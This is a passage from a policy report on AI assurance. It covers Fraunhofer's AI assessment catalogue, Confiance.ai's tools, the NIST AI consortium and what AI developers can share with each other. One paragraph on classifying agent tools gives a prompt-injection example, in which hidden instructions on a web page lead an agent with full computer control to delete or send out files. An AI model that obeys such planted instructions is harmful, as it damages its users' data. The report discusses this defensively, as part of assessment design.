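The most obvious reason is size, since large language models have billions of parameters. They also rely on attention layers, and Akinwande and colleagues say that calculating bounds efficiently for these layers remains an open problem. Even a much faster verifier would still need a defined property to check.

In the taxiing problem, two numbers describe the state, a line on the ground separates safe from unsafe positions, and two equations predict where the aircraft goes next. A general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and uses other programs has no comparable description. To write one, developers would need a precise definition of a harmful result, a model of everything users might ask, and a way to predict what people and computers would do with each output. They can do this for narrow properties, such as whether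 a program the model wrote contains a particular error, but the proof then covers only the program and not the model.

Searching for failures transfers more easily, because it needs only a way to generate tests and recognise bad results. Monitors can transfer too, since software can check an AI agent's action before it takes effect and then block it or ask a person to decide. But the methods are less effective here, because a harmful request can look ordinary and a monitor may have no simple measure to check, such as distance from a centreline.

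Handing over control is harder in the air than on a taxiway because an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Similarly, stopping an AI agent partway through moving a company's data to a new system may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish. Developers have to design a safe way to pause or undo each kind of task before a monitor can rely on it.

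## How have Fraunhofer institutes and France's Confiance.ai developed assurance methods?

Publicly funded researchers in Germany and France have tried to write procedures that a company could apply to almost any AI product, whereas DARPA paid for tools that its contractors tried out on particular vehicles. Much of the German work comes from one institute of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a permanent organisation for applied research. The main product of this work is a 160-page catalogue for assessing AI. The French work came from Confiance.ai, a programme of about fifty companies and laboratories that ran from 2021 to September 2024.

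### How Fraunhofer's funding shapes its research

Fraunhofer has 75 institutes and more than 30,000 employees. Most of its work is contract research, which cost €3.15 billion in 2025. Fraunhofer's *Finances* lists three sources of funding for this research. Companies paid €966 million, including €198 million in licence fees. Public projects, most of which the institutes win in competition, brought in €1,254 million. The remaining amount, about €930 million or 30%, was base funding, a regular grant paid nine-tenths by the federal government and one-tenth by the states.

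Fraunhofer allows base funding to cover no more than a third of contract research, so an institute has to find at least two euros elsewhere for every euro of grant. When taxpayer-funded projects are counted along with base funding, German governments and the EU finance almost two-thirds of the work, though Fraunhofer presents the rule as a sign of its closeness to the market.

Each institute is under separate pressure to raise money. According to the OECD, each manages its own budget and looks after its own market. Fraunhofer's annual report for 2025, *Innovations for People and Markets*, describes the institutes as separate profit centres and introduces an indicator of each one's viability, which covers its current finances, the balance between its sources of income and its capacity for innovation.

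Suppose a Fraunhofer institute spends €30 million a year and gets the usual 30% as base funding. Its director can spend up to €9 million on research that nobody has ordered, but assurance research has to share that money with everything else the institute wants to explore. The other €21 million depends on what ministries and companies want. Companies will pay for tests of their own products or for help with the AI Act, but research on general assurance methods needs base funding or an interested ministry. Ministry funding can also shrink, as it did in 2025, when federal project funding for Fraunhofer fell by 11%.

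An institute that needs clients has a reason to produce assurance methods people can use, and base funding lets it look further ahead than its clients do. Fraunhofer aims for results that will matter within five to ten years, whereas most of SEMATECH's money went to projects due within three years.

Fraunhofer also has some long-term funding outside the formula. ATHENE, a national cybersecurity centre that two of its institutes run with three universities, received €26 million from the federal government and the state of Hesse in 2025. A similar arrangement for AI assurance would let researchers work on general methods without first finding a client.

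### What companies gain from working with Fraunhofer

*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) matched Fraunhofer's confidential contract records with a regular survey of German firms. It estimated that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects added up to 18% growth in sales and 12% in productivity. Firms that repeatedly worked with Fraunhofer gained more, and projects that created new technology had larger effects than those that only introduced existing technology.

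The main difficulty is that already successful firms may be more likely to hire Fraunhofer. Economists usually address this with an instrument, something that affects whether a firm hires Fraunhofer but has no other effect on its growth. Comin and colleagues had no natural instrument, so they constructed one from statistical patterns in the data. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about those patterns that are hard to check.

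The size of the main result is also hard to believe. For a firm with sales of €10 million that spends €100,000 with Fraunhofer, a 1% increase in that spending is €1,000, while 1.3 percentage points of extra growth is €130,000 in sales. In their VoxEU summary of an earlier version, the same researchers estimated that each extra euro spent with Fraunhofer was associated with about €13 of sales, or €13,000 for this firm. That is roughly €3 of value added per euro after deducting what firms buy from suppliers. The €13 estimate is more plausible, although some of those sales may have come at the expense of competitors.

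Estimates for the whole economy are larger still. Grant, Figus and Schubert (2022), in *Understanding the macroeconomic Effects of public Research*, compared German regions and fed the results into a model of the national economy. They concluded that Fraunhofer raises Germany's GDP by 1.6% and employment by 437,000 jobs, on a budget of €2.8 billion. Schubert, who also worked on the study with Comin, is employed by a Fraunhofer institute. The most favourable evidence would be more convincing if researchers with no connection to Fraunhofer had reproduced it, though his affiliation doesn't make the results wrong.

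*Industry-Science-Interaction in Innovation* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Rammer, 2024), a study of German firms' work with public science in general, points to a different conclusion about contract research. It used survey data from 2013 to 2020 to compare firms that began working with universities or public institutes with similar firms that did not. It covered joint research, contract research and consulting, licensing, and staff exchanges. Only joint research increased sales of new products, and only when the government subsidised it.

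The two results can both be right, because Carioli and colleagues measured sales of new products rather than total sales, and Fraunhofer may be better at contract research than the average public laboratory. Carioli and colleagues suggest that joint research might work better because partners can change direction and pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas a contract fixes the content of the research at the start. Being able to change direction matters for assurance because nobody knows at the start which failures a test will find.

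Companies probably gain from working with Fraunhofer, though nobody has measured the gain precisely. None of these studies looks at safety. A firm could increase its sales by getting a product approved sooner, even if the product were no safer.

### The assessment catalogue, applied to a pedestrian detector

The catalogue comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute near Bonn that specialises in data analysis and AI. The institute announced in *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019) that it would write the catalogue with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) to give testing organisations a basis for judging AI applications. Lawyers and philosophers joined the work, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported it. The institute planned to publish the catalogue in early 2020 but published it in July 2021.

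*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023, English edition) is written for both developers and assessors. One of its examples is software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. The steps below follow the guideline's procedure, with some details and figures added for illustration.

1. **Define the application.** The assessor needs to know what the software does, where it will run and where it ends. The detector includes the neural network, the steps that prepare images for it, and any conventional software that checks its output for consistency. It does not include the software that plans the car's route.
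2. **Analyse the protection needs.** The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor considers how much damage a failure could do. A missed pedestrian may die, so the need is high for reliability and for safety. Data protection also matters because the camera films passers-by.
3. **Identify the risks and set objectives.** Reliability alone has five risk areas. The detector may miss someone in ordinary conditions. It may fail when the image is noisy or someone has tampered with it. It may give an answer when it should reject the image, for instance because mud covers the lens. Its estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong. Finally, its performance may decline as traffic changes or as the network continues to learn.
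4. **Choose criteria.** The developer turns each objective into something measurable where possible. For ordinary conditions, a criterion might be that the detector misses no more than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight.
5. **Document the measures.** These fall under data, the AI component, its embedding (the surrounding software and hardware) and operation. The developer might collect more images of children, train the network on noisy pictures, add a second sensor, and check for changes in performance once the car is in use.
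6. **Judge each risk area and dimension.** The developer argues from the measures and test results that the criteria have been met, and the assessor decides whether the argument holds. The results for the five risk areas then feed into a summary for reliability.
7. **Judge the application as a whole.** Improving one dimension can make another worse. A deeper network may recognise more pedestrians but be harder to explain, and publishing its settings may help attackers.

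The last steps amount to an assurance case, although Poretschkin and colleagues call it a "safeguarding argumentation". The catalogue helps most with making an assessment complete. For example, a developer who has tested only for missed pedestrians in good weather will find four more risk areas to address under reliability. Every criterion and measure has its own code, so an assessor can trace a conclusion back to the evidence for it.

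It helps much less with the fourth step, because someone still has to choose the threshold. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation, which developers commonly score from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. A German plan for AI standards recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Most other uses have no agreed equivalent, and for fairness there isn't even agreement on what to measure. The catalogue leaves such choices to be made case by case.

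Testing against a threshold can also take a lot of data. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 pedestrians with no misses. Making the same claim for rain, snow and darkness separately would take another 3,000 for each. A developer could manage this for a few conditions but, as with the taxiing aircraft, not for every combination of them.

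The catalogue deliberately leaves out the quality of program code and the security of hardware, which existing standards address. It also leaves out how different AI models interact. That is a more serious omission for a self-driving car, which might use one network to detect pedestrians and another to predict where they will walk. Both networks could pass their own assessments and still fail when used together.

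An assessor can use the catalogue without running tests, by checking whether the developer's documents are plausible, complete and appropriate. This is cheaper but depends on the developer's honesty and competence. For something as dangerous as a car, the assessor should run at least some independent tests, which the catalogue also allows.

### KI-Absicherung and Certified AI

The KI-Absicherung ("AI safeguarding") project dealt only with the car industry. Fraunhofer IAIS's web page *AI Assessment Catalog* describes it as an effort by car makers, suppliers, technology companies and research institutes to work out how to prove that AI in self-driving vehicles works. The subject suited a joint project because the car makers all needed to argue that learned components were safe.

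In the broader Certified AI (*Zertifizierte KI*) project, Fraunhofer IAIS, the BSI and the German standards institute DIN set out to develop criteria, methods and tools for testing AI systems, and to turn them into standards. Fraunhofer IAIS has expertise in machine learning, the BSI has long experience of setting and recognising security tests, and DIN can bring interested parties together to agree on a standard. The BSI's involvement is probably the most valuable, because a test report is worth more if a public authority recognises the method used.

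The state government also had an economic motive. When Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI announced the catalogue, Andreas Pinkwart, then the state's economics minister, said certification would secure the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" ("AI made in Germany"). A mark can only indicate quality if some products fail to get it, which may be awkward for a government that wants to promote local companies.

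Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025) says that the institute led both projects and that companies worldwide already benefit from their results. It calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany, and says that numerous companies use it and that it has influenced international standards. It also says that the institute has examined many AI applications by its own criteria. The release doesn't name any of the companies, say how many applications failed or give an example of a fault that an assessment found. The claims may well be true, but the institute making them sells the assessments.

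### Writing the criteria and selling the assessments

The 2025 release announced a new department for AI assurance and assessments, the institute's sixth. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, a company can hire the department to work out which rules apply to its system, design technical safeguards, write test requirements, or test the system and deliver a "scientific evaluation report".

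The institute could therefore advise a client on how to build a system and then assess it against the institute's own criteria. It's unclear from its list of services whether it would do all of this for one client, or whether it keeps advisers and assessors apart. Accountants and certification bodies face a similar conflict of interest. The institute could benefit from writing lenient criteria, which would please clients who want a good report, or complicated ones, which would create more demand for its help.

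Combining the two roles also helps improve the criteria, because people who assess real systems find out which ones are unclear or impossible to check and can correct them. The catalogue is free, so a company can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else. That is a useful safeguard, as long as other assessors understand the criteria well enough to compete with the people who wrote them.

In MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative, the institute also worked with the accounting firm PwC Germany, the engineering association VDE, the testing venture TÜV AI.Lab and others on a voluntary minimum standard for low-risk AI. The standard builds on the catalogue. Involving more organisations makes it harder for one institute to shape the criteria to suit itself, but several of these partners also have a commercial interest in more testing.

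### How Confiance.ai worked

Confiance.ai started from the needs of large industrial companies. IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute, ran the programme, and France 2030, a €54 billion government investment plan, funded it. The 13 founding members were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations. *Confiance.ai Day*, published by CEA-List, a participating laboratory, reports a total of 25 industrial partners, including 15 start-ups, and 17 academic partners. It does not give the programme's budget.

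This membership fits the lesson from Japan's research consortia fairly well. An aircraft maker, a car maker and a supplier of industrial gases rarely compete for customers, but all wanted to use neural networks in products or factories where mistakes are expensive. The members organised the work into seven research projects and provided problems from their own operations. Company staff also held the leading positions, with Juliette Mattioli of Thales chairing the steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chairing the executive committee.

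In March 2024 Confiance.ai's founding members released an "end-to-end" method that covers an AI component from the first requirements to daily use. It came with more than 60 software components, about 30 of which the programme had developed. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) sorts the software into nine groups. Six follow the stages of the work: engineering the whole system, managing data, managing models, evaluation, deployment and operation. The other three deal with robustness, explainability and uncertainty.

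Renault used the method on a system that inspects welds on vehicle frames. Renault already knew that the system could work, but its quality managers were reluctant to rely on it, especially for critical welds. Applied to this problem, the method would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers specify which defects the system must find and what should happen when it is unsure.
2. They collect images of good and bad welds, and record where each image came from and who labelled it.
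3. They train the model and keep a record of each version, so that they can trace a later fault to a particular change.
4. They evaluate it. For robustness, they vary the lighting and the camera angle. For explainability, they check that the model bases its verdict on the weld and not, say, on a mark beside it. For uncertainty, they check that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.
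5. They install the model in the welding station and make sure it behaves there as it did in testing.
6. They monitor it in use and pass doubtful welds to an operator.

The partners used the tools for robustness, explainability and monitoring on Renault's system, and IRT SystemX calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The case shows why a company might want assurance even when no regulator requires it, since Renault's own managers needed convincing. But IRT SystemX doesn't report how many bad welds the system missed, or whether the managers accepted it for critical welds.

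Thales tried the method on software that finds objects in aerial images. The company checked the algorithm, added artificial images to the training data, and used the programme's scores for different aspects of trustworthiness to evaluate and monitor performance. IRT SystemX describes these as first steps towards using a learned component in a critical system, and gives no figures for this case either.

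### A tool for counting gas bottles

The only performance figure in IRT SystemX's account comes from Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles for its inventory. The counting model made mistakes at night and in rain or snow. Air Liquide changed the pictures before the model processed them, instead of retraining it on more night-time pictures. One step removed water droplets and snowflakes from the image, and another used generative AI to make a night scene look like day. The original model then counted the bottles as if conditions were normal.

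According to IRT SystemX, Air Liquide made fewer counting errors on night shifts and achieved precision above 98%. Without the figure from before the change or the number of images, it is unclear how much the tool improved the count. "Precision" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the share of detections that are correct, which does not account for objects the system misses. A system that found only half the bottles but never mistook another object for one would have a precision of 100%.

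The tool also creates a new assurance problem. A generative model that fills in what a dark scene probably looks like could add or remove a bottle, and the counting model could not detect the error. The risk is small for an inventory, because somebody can recount the bottles. In a car or an aircraft, engineers would have to show that the image transformation was safe, which might be harder than testing the original network at night.

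This is mostly a gain in capability, because the counter now works in more conditions. The assurance work identified which conditions caused trouble and checked whether the change helped. Confiance.ai evidently helped its partners improve their systems, but there is much less published evidence that it helped them judge whether a system was safe.

### What the European Trustworthy AI Association took over

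In March 2024 the partners announced a foundation to look after the tools once the programme ended. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, later reported that the European Trustworthy AI Foundation would spread the programme's tools and methods, build a European community around common standards, keep the tools in line with regulation and contribute to a scheme for evaluating and labelling AI systems. IRT SystemX and several large companies eventually set up the body as the European Trustworthy AI Association.

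In July 2026, IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* described the association as working daily to bring together companies, laboratories, regulators and certification bodies. This suggests that the association still existed, but it is weak evidence of activity because the page doesn't give the number of members, software releases or users. Better evidence would be recent updates to the main tools, fixes from companies that had not been in the programme, and staff employed to maintain the software.

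Other organisations continued parts of Confiance.ai's work. ActuIA reported that Airbus Protect was offering tools for complying with regulation and that Sopra Steria was helping companies put trustworthy AI into production. IRT SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec had set up a specialised master's degree, and the Confiance.ai community was planning a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. Researchers also planned new projects on generative AI, models that combine physics with machine learning, and cybersecurity.

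Commercial services may keep some of the methods in use longer than an association could, because customers pay for them. But companies will maintain the parts that sell. A tool that helps a client complete its AI Act paperwork is easier to sell than one that measures whether a network's confidence is justified, even if the second does more for safety.

### A permanent institute or a temporary programme?

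Fraunhofer IAIS's main advantage is that it can keep people on the same problem. Maximilian Poretschkin worked on the catalogue from the start and now heads the assurance department. The institute grew from about 280 employees in 2019 to about 380 in 2025. When the AI Act arrived, it already had people who had spent years working out how to assess AI. A temporary programme has to hire or borrow such people and loses many of them when its funding ends. However, those who return to Renault or Thales may be more useful there than in a research institute, because people who have used a method are often the best way to spread it inside a company.

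A permanent institute should also find maintenance easier, but its funding doesn't guarantee that maintenance will happen. Clients pay more readily for new assessments than for revisions of a free document. The catalogue's 2023 English edition was a translation of the 2021 text and still discussed the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. Software is harder to maintain than a document, because a testing tool may stop working when the libraries it relies on change. Confiance.ai therefore took a greater risk than Fraunhofer by leaving more than 60 components for a new association to maintain.

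Confiance.ai, a temporary programme, had better access to industrial data. Its partners provided real problems and tested the tools inside their own engineering systems. Fraunhofer IAIS also works with real systems, but for one client at a time. It describes one client only as "a large international company" and another as "an international technology corporation", so outsiders can't check the results or learn which products had problems. Confiance.ai's companies let IRT SystemX name them and describe what they had done. They also decided what to disclose, which may be why the public examples are all successes.

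The two models differ less than they first appear to. IRT SystemX is a lasting institute that had run AI projects for industry for years, so it could keep some of the programme's knowledge after 2024. Fraunhofer depends on temporary projects such as Certified AI for much of its income. The French approach would have been better if it had set aside money at the start for a few people at IRT SystemX to maintain the most useful tools for several years after the programme ended. Fraunhofer IAIS could ask clients to let it publish anonymous figures on the faults it finds in its assessments, which would give other developers some of the knowledge that Confiance.ai's partners gained by working together.

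## What has the US government's AI consortium at NIST done?

The AI Consortium at NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, has nearly four times as many members as Confiance.ai had, but it relies on whatever staff, data and facilities its members choose to lend. Between 2024 and autumn 2026 it published only two ways of classifying the tools that AI agents use and a short account of three other pieces of work. NIST published much more on AI testing in its own name, and it is hard to tell how much the consortium contributed to that.

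### From the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the AI Consortium

NIST (2023) called for members on 2 November 2023, a day after the government announced a US AI Safety Institute that the consortium was to support. President Biden had just signed an executive order that gave NIST a long list of AI tasks, many due within nine months. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, more than 600 organisations had applied by mid-January.

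The consortium launched on 8 February 2024 with over 200 members, and NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) reports more than 280 members by June and lists five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and safety and security. By December the consortium had more than 290 members.

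Progress then slowed. NIST had closed the consortium to new members and expected to take applications again in 2025, but it did not issue a new call until May 2026. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to convene the consortium. Eight months later, in slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its plans. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, about a year after the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

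Membership has fallen since 2024. NIST's list, updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190 entries, with a few universities appearing twice. Of the 22 original members whose names began with A in NIST (2024), only seven remain. Among the 15 missing are Accenture, the chip maker AMD, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, a trade union body. NIST has not explained the fall. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new aims, so some may have objected to them and others may never have returned the form.

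The most important AI developers stayed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. So did Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman, which supplied vehicles for DARPA's programme.

### Old and new aims

NIST set out the consortium's original aims in a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), and replaced them in a second notice (NIST, 2026).

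| | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A new measurement science for AI | The same |
| Purpose | Development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI, particularly the most advanced systems | Development and use of AI |
| Basis | Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and NIST's framework for managing AI risks | A 2020 law on AI research, Trump's executive order on removing barriers to AI, and the AI Action Plan |

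When NIST announced the change, it added the aims of building an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investing in science that uses AI, and promoting American AI technology.

In March 2025, EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reported that a new agreement for consortium members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted, and asked members to prioritize reducing ideological bias. The agreement also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content.

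By October 2026, NIST's application page listed 11 areas of expertise, down from 17 in the 2023 notice. NIST had removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teamwork and the study of AI's social setting, and added security vulnerabilities. The page also uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI", because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use that term.

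The consortium's work may change less than the language used to describe it. A way to measure how often a chatbot leaks private data is useful for both safety and adoption. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists the new notice's focus areas, which include chemical and biological risks, monitoring after deployment and, once again, authenticating digital content. But measurement only provides assurance when somebody sets a requirement. The 2023 notice at least named the qualities a system should have, while the 2026 aims don't specify what the measurements should show.

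Another change, in how open the consortium is, matters more for spillovers. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The October 2026 application page repeats much of the surrounding passage but omits those words, and NIST now offers the complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes only to members.

### What members sign and what they contribute

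An organisation applies with a letter describing the role it would play and the expertise, data or products it would bring. NIST screens applicants, takes suitable ones in order of application, and asks them to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It can offer a different agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. Each member must name everyone who will take part, even informally, and a new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment.

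Members can offer expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or rooms for workshops. NIST doesn't guarantee that it will use what they offer. Its published terms set no minimum amount of work, so a company could satisfy them by sending one employee to occasional video calls.

It is unclear whether members pay anything. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported an annual fee of $1,000 in 2024, while PolicyRisk described the 2026 consortium as free to join. NIST may have dropped the fee, or PolicyRisk may have meant only that applying is free. Even if all 290 members had paid, NIST would have collected only $290,000 a year, less than 0.2% of SEMATECH's annual budget.

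### One permitted paragraph

In July 2026, NIST told members that the amended agreement allows them to make only one public statement about the consortium, in words that NIST supplies. The member states that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, and that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST's guidance adds: "Any further public statements should not be made." Members may repost NIST's own announcements. Members who want to publish something like an opinion article must send NIST the draft for its public affairs office to review and clear.

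NIST has a good reason for part of this rule, which stops a chatbot maker from advertising its membership as proof that the chatbot is safe. A narrower ban on claims of endorsement would also have prevented that. As written, the rule seems to stop a member from telling the public, for example, that its task group had never met or that half the group opposed a draft. Outsiders therefore depend on NIST for nearly everything they learn about the consortium, and NIST has an interest in making it look successful.

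### A network compared with a centre

At SEMATECH, managers could assign engineers to a machine for a year and pay a supplier to fix it. Fraunhofer IAIS kept some of the same people on its assessment catalogue for years. NIST's consortium can do neither. Its experts work for its member organisations, which can give them more urgent tasks at any time. NIST's own scientists can carry a project forward, but they also have to work on the agency's other AI programmes.

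SEMATECH's compulsory dues also prevented members from leaving others to pay. Members of NIST's consortium can wait for others to do the work and lose nothing, especially if NIST publishes the results.

Inventing a replacement for traceability needs a few people to work on one problem for years, and a network of this kind is badly suited to that. It is better suited to jobs that need a little knowledge from many people, such as commenting on a draft or agreeing on terms.

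### The six task groups of 2026

NIST's announcement of May 2026 divided the work among six task groups.

| Task group | What it is meant to deliver |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | A preliminary standard for checking an AI system against its design requirements and its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
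| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked account of the gaps, barriers and open questions in AI evaluation |
| BENGAL | Ways to reduce misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and weakness to attack in large language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | An exchange of ideas on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field |

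The zero-draft group comes closest to AI assurance as Boeing's engineers would understand it. One of its drafts covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which the US government calls TEVV. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A network might pass verification by estimating an aircraft's position as accurately as its specification requires, yet still let the aircraft leave the runway at a crossing where the markings disappear, because the specification did not mention crossings. A standard would need to make developers check both. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines of its zero drafts on TEVV and documentation, but not yet the full texts.

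In Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST evaluates systems that other organisations submit. A tool kit for annotation would presumably help people label the results consistently. If two reviewers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, a count of harmful answers means little. Such a tool kit could become an assurance method, but ARIA's results cannot yet serve as approval. According to NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, the research is exploratory and NIST will not use it for oversight or certification.

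BENGAL stands for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST runs the group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to help analysts use language models with confidence. The group has an advantage over the others because it works on a defined use for a customer it has to convince. An analyst can say what harm a wrong or leaked answer would cause, which is much harder to specify for a general-purpose chatbot.

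The remaining groups have more modest goals. Documentation cards would let a buyer compare two systems more easily, but a well-designed card can still contain false or flattering claims. A list of open questions may help researchers choose projects. The chemical and biological group continues work that the consortium began in 2024. In its announcement, NIST gave no deadlines for the six groups and did not explain how it would judge their success.

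### What the consortium produced in 2024 and 2025

Much of the consortium's original agenda was meant to help NIST carry out Biden's executive order. NIST published the first results, four draft documents, in April 2024, about two months after the consortium launched, so members had little time to influence them. Members may have improved the later versions, but NIST also invited public comments, so it is impossible to tell how much the consortium contributed.

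Members met only online until December 2024, when they gathered at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three pieces of work that they presented there:

- findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- lessons on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's abilities, the likely threats and the design of the test
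- an assessment of the safeguards that developers use to prevent deliberate misuse of models they offer as a service.

These are sensible subjects, and companies might avoid discussing the biological work without a neutral host. NIST's account shows that the groups were active but doesn't include their findings.

The consortium's fullest published result is NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from August 2025. It came out of a workshop that January, where about 140 experts discussed how to classify the tools that AI agents use. Participants suggested seven ways of sorting tools, for example by what they do, how much harm they could cause, or how easy they are to monitor. They did not choose one, and NIST published two example classifications.

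The simpler example sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive its surroundings (such as a web search), reason (such as a calculator), or act (such as a program that sends messages or moves a robotic arm).

The other example is more useful for assurance. It classifies tool use by whether the tool can only read information or can also change things, and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions meant to mislead an agent. A research agent that can only read may give its user a bad answer, but an agent with full control of a computer might delete files or send them to a stranger. The second agent needs much stronger evidence of safety, and a buyer could use the classification to ask for it.

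This is a good way to organise a safety assessment, but it is not a test, because it doesn't specify how many hidden instructions a developer should try or how many successful attacks would be too many. If the workshop lasted a day, it took 140 days of experts' time, which is more than half a working year for one person. One researcher at a permanent institute might have produced something similar in that time, though probably with less knowledge of how different companies build their agents.

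NIST does not appear to have published a test of any AI system as the consortium's work. Other parts of the agency do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates leading models, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new service, run by a NIST division, that lets developers have models tested on data the models have not seen.

### Did work resume in August 2026?

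In late July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, although its May notice had called them "ongoing". NIST was still sorting out the paperwork and telling members what to do if an amendment was missing or named the wrong lead researcher.

There is no public evidence that the groups started on time. NIST updated its list of members and its application page in October, so it was still recruiting, but it does not appear to have announced a meeting, a draft or a result from any task group since August. The groups may well be working without any public sign of it, since members cannot say so in their own words and NIST shares the full list of activities only with them.

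### Is a cheap and open consortium worth having?

Supporters can point to benefits that would not appear in a list of publications, starting with the consortium's broad membership. Small companies that could never have paid SEMATECH's $1 million minimum can join alongside OpenAI, as can universities, banks and the New York Public Library. Standards need broad agreement, and NIST is more likely to hear early that a proposed test is impractical if the people who would have to run it are members. NIST's March 2026 slides also list the consortium agreement among the legal arrangements that give the agency access to private benchmarks and company data.

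The consortium can be criticised for having few results that outsiders can see. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* criticised NIST for not publicly sharing records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, given the accounts of the plenary and the workshop. But those accounts contain little for a body that brought together nearly 300 organisations, and they mostly describe discussion.

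Judging by the consortium's documented outputs, its critics have the better argument. It has collected expert opinion and produced a useful vocabulary for AI agents, but it has not published a repeatable procedure for judging whether a system is safe. Its low cost is a fair reason to keep it, since a single good standard would justify the effort, but a poor reason to expect it to replace a funded research programme. NIST could make the consortium's value much easier to judge by publishing the list of goals and outcomes it has promised its members.

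## What can competitors share, and what stops them?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to NIST's consortium, but membership doesn't oblige them to show one another anything. A company's willingness to share information depends largely on how much it could hurt its business. It can publish a new way of measuring a network's errors with little risk, but publishing a list of the errors in a product it sells may drive away customers and attract lawsuits.

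### Methods, data, incidents, results and models

| What companies share | Who gains | Who takes the risk | What makes sharing possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance methods | All developers, regulators and buyers | The company that paid for the work, which loses a head start | Publication, or a standards body |
| Test data | Developers that have little of their own | The company that collected the data, and people who appear in it | A neutral host that keeps the data and runs the tests |
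| Incident reports | Developers of similar systems, and their users | The company that had the incident | Confidential reports to a body that removes the names |
| Test results | Buyers, regulators and companies that did well | Companies that did badly | A promise to publish, made before anyone knows the results |
| Access to models | Outside testers, and developers that want an independent check | The developer, whose trade secrets may leak | A contract for supervised access |

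Test data is expensive to collect, and a test loses its value once developers have trained their systems on it. A host such as NIST can deal with both problems by running each system on data that its developer never sees.

Incident reports are harder to share, because the company that files one takes all the risk while its rivals also benefit from the lesson. US aviation has had a partial answer since the 1970s. Pilots and mechanics report near misses to NASA, which is not their regulator and which removes names before publishing anything. The same scheme would protect AI developers less well. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies build the largest AI models, so readers could often guess which one had the incident.

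Companies have begun to give rivals some access to their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, all of which were already public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, since the developer could fix faults before release, but it would also reveal what the company was about to launch.

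### SEMATECH's exclusivity rules

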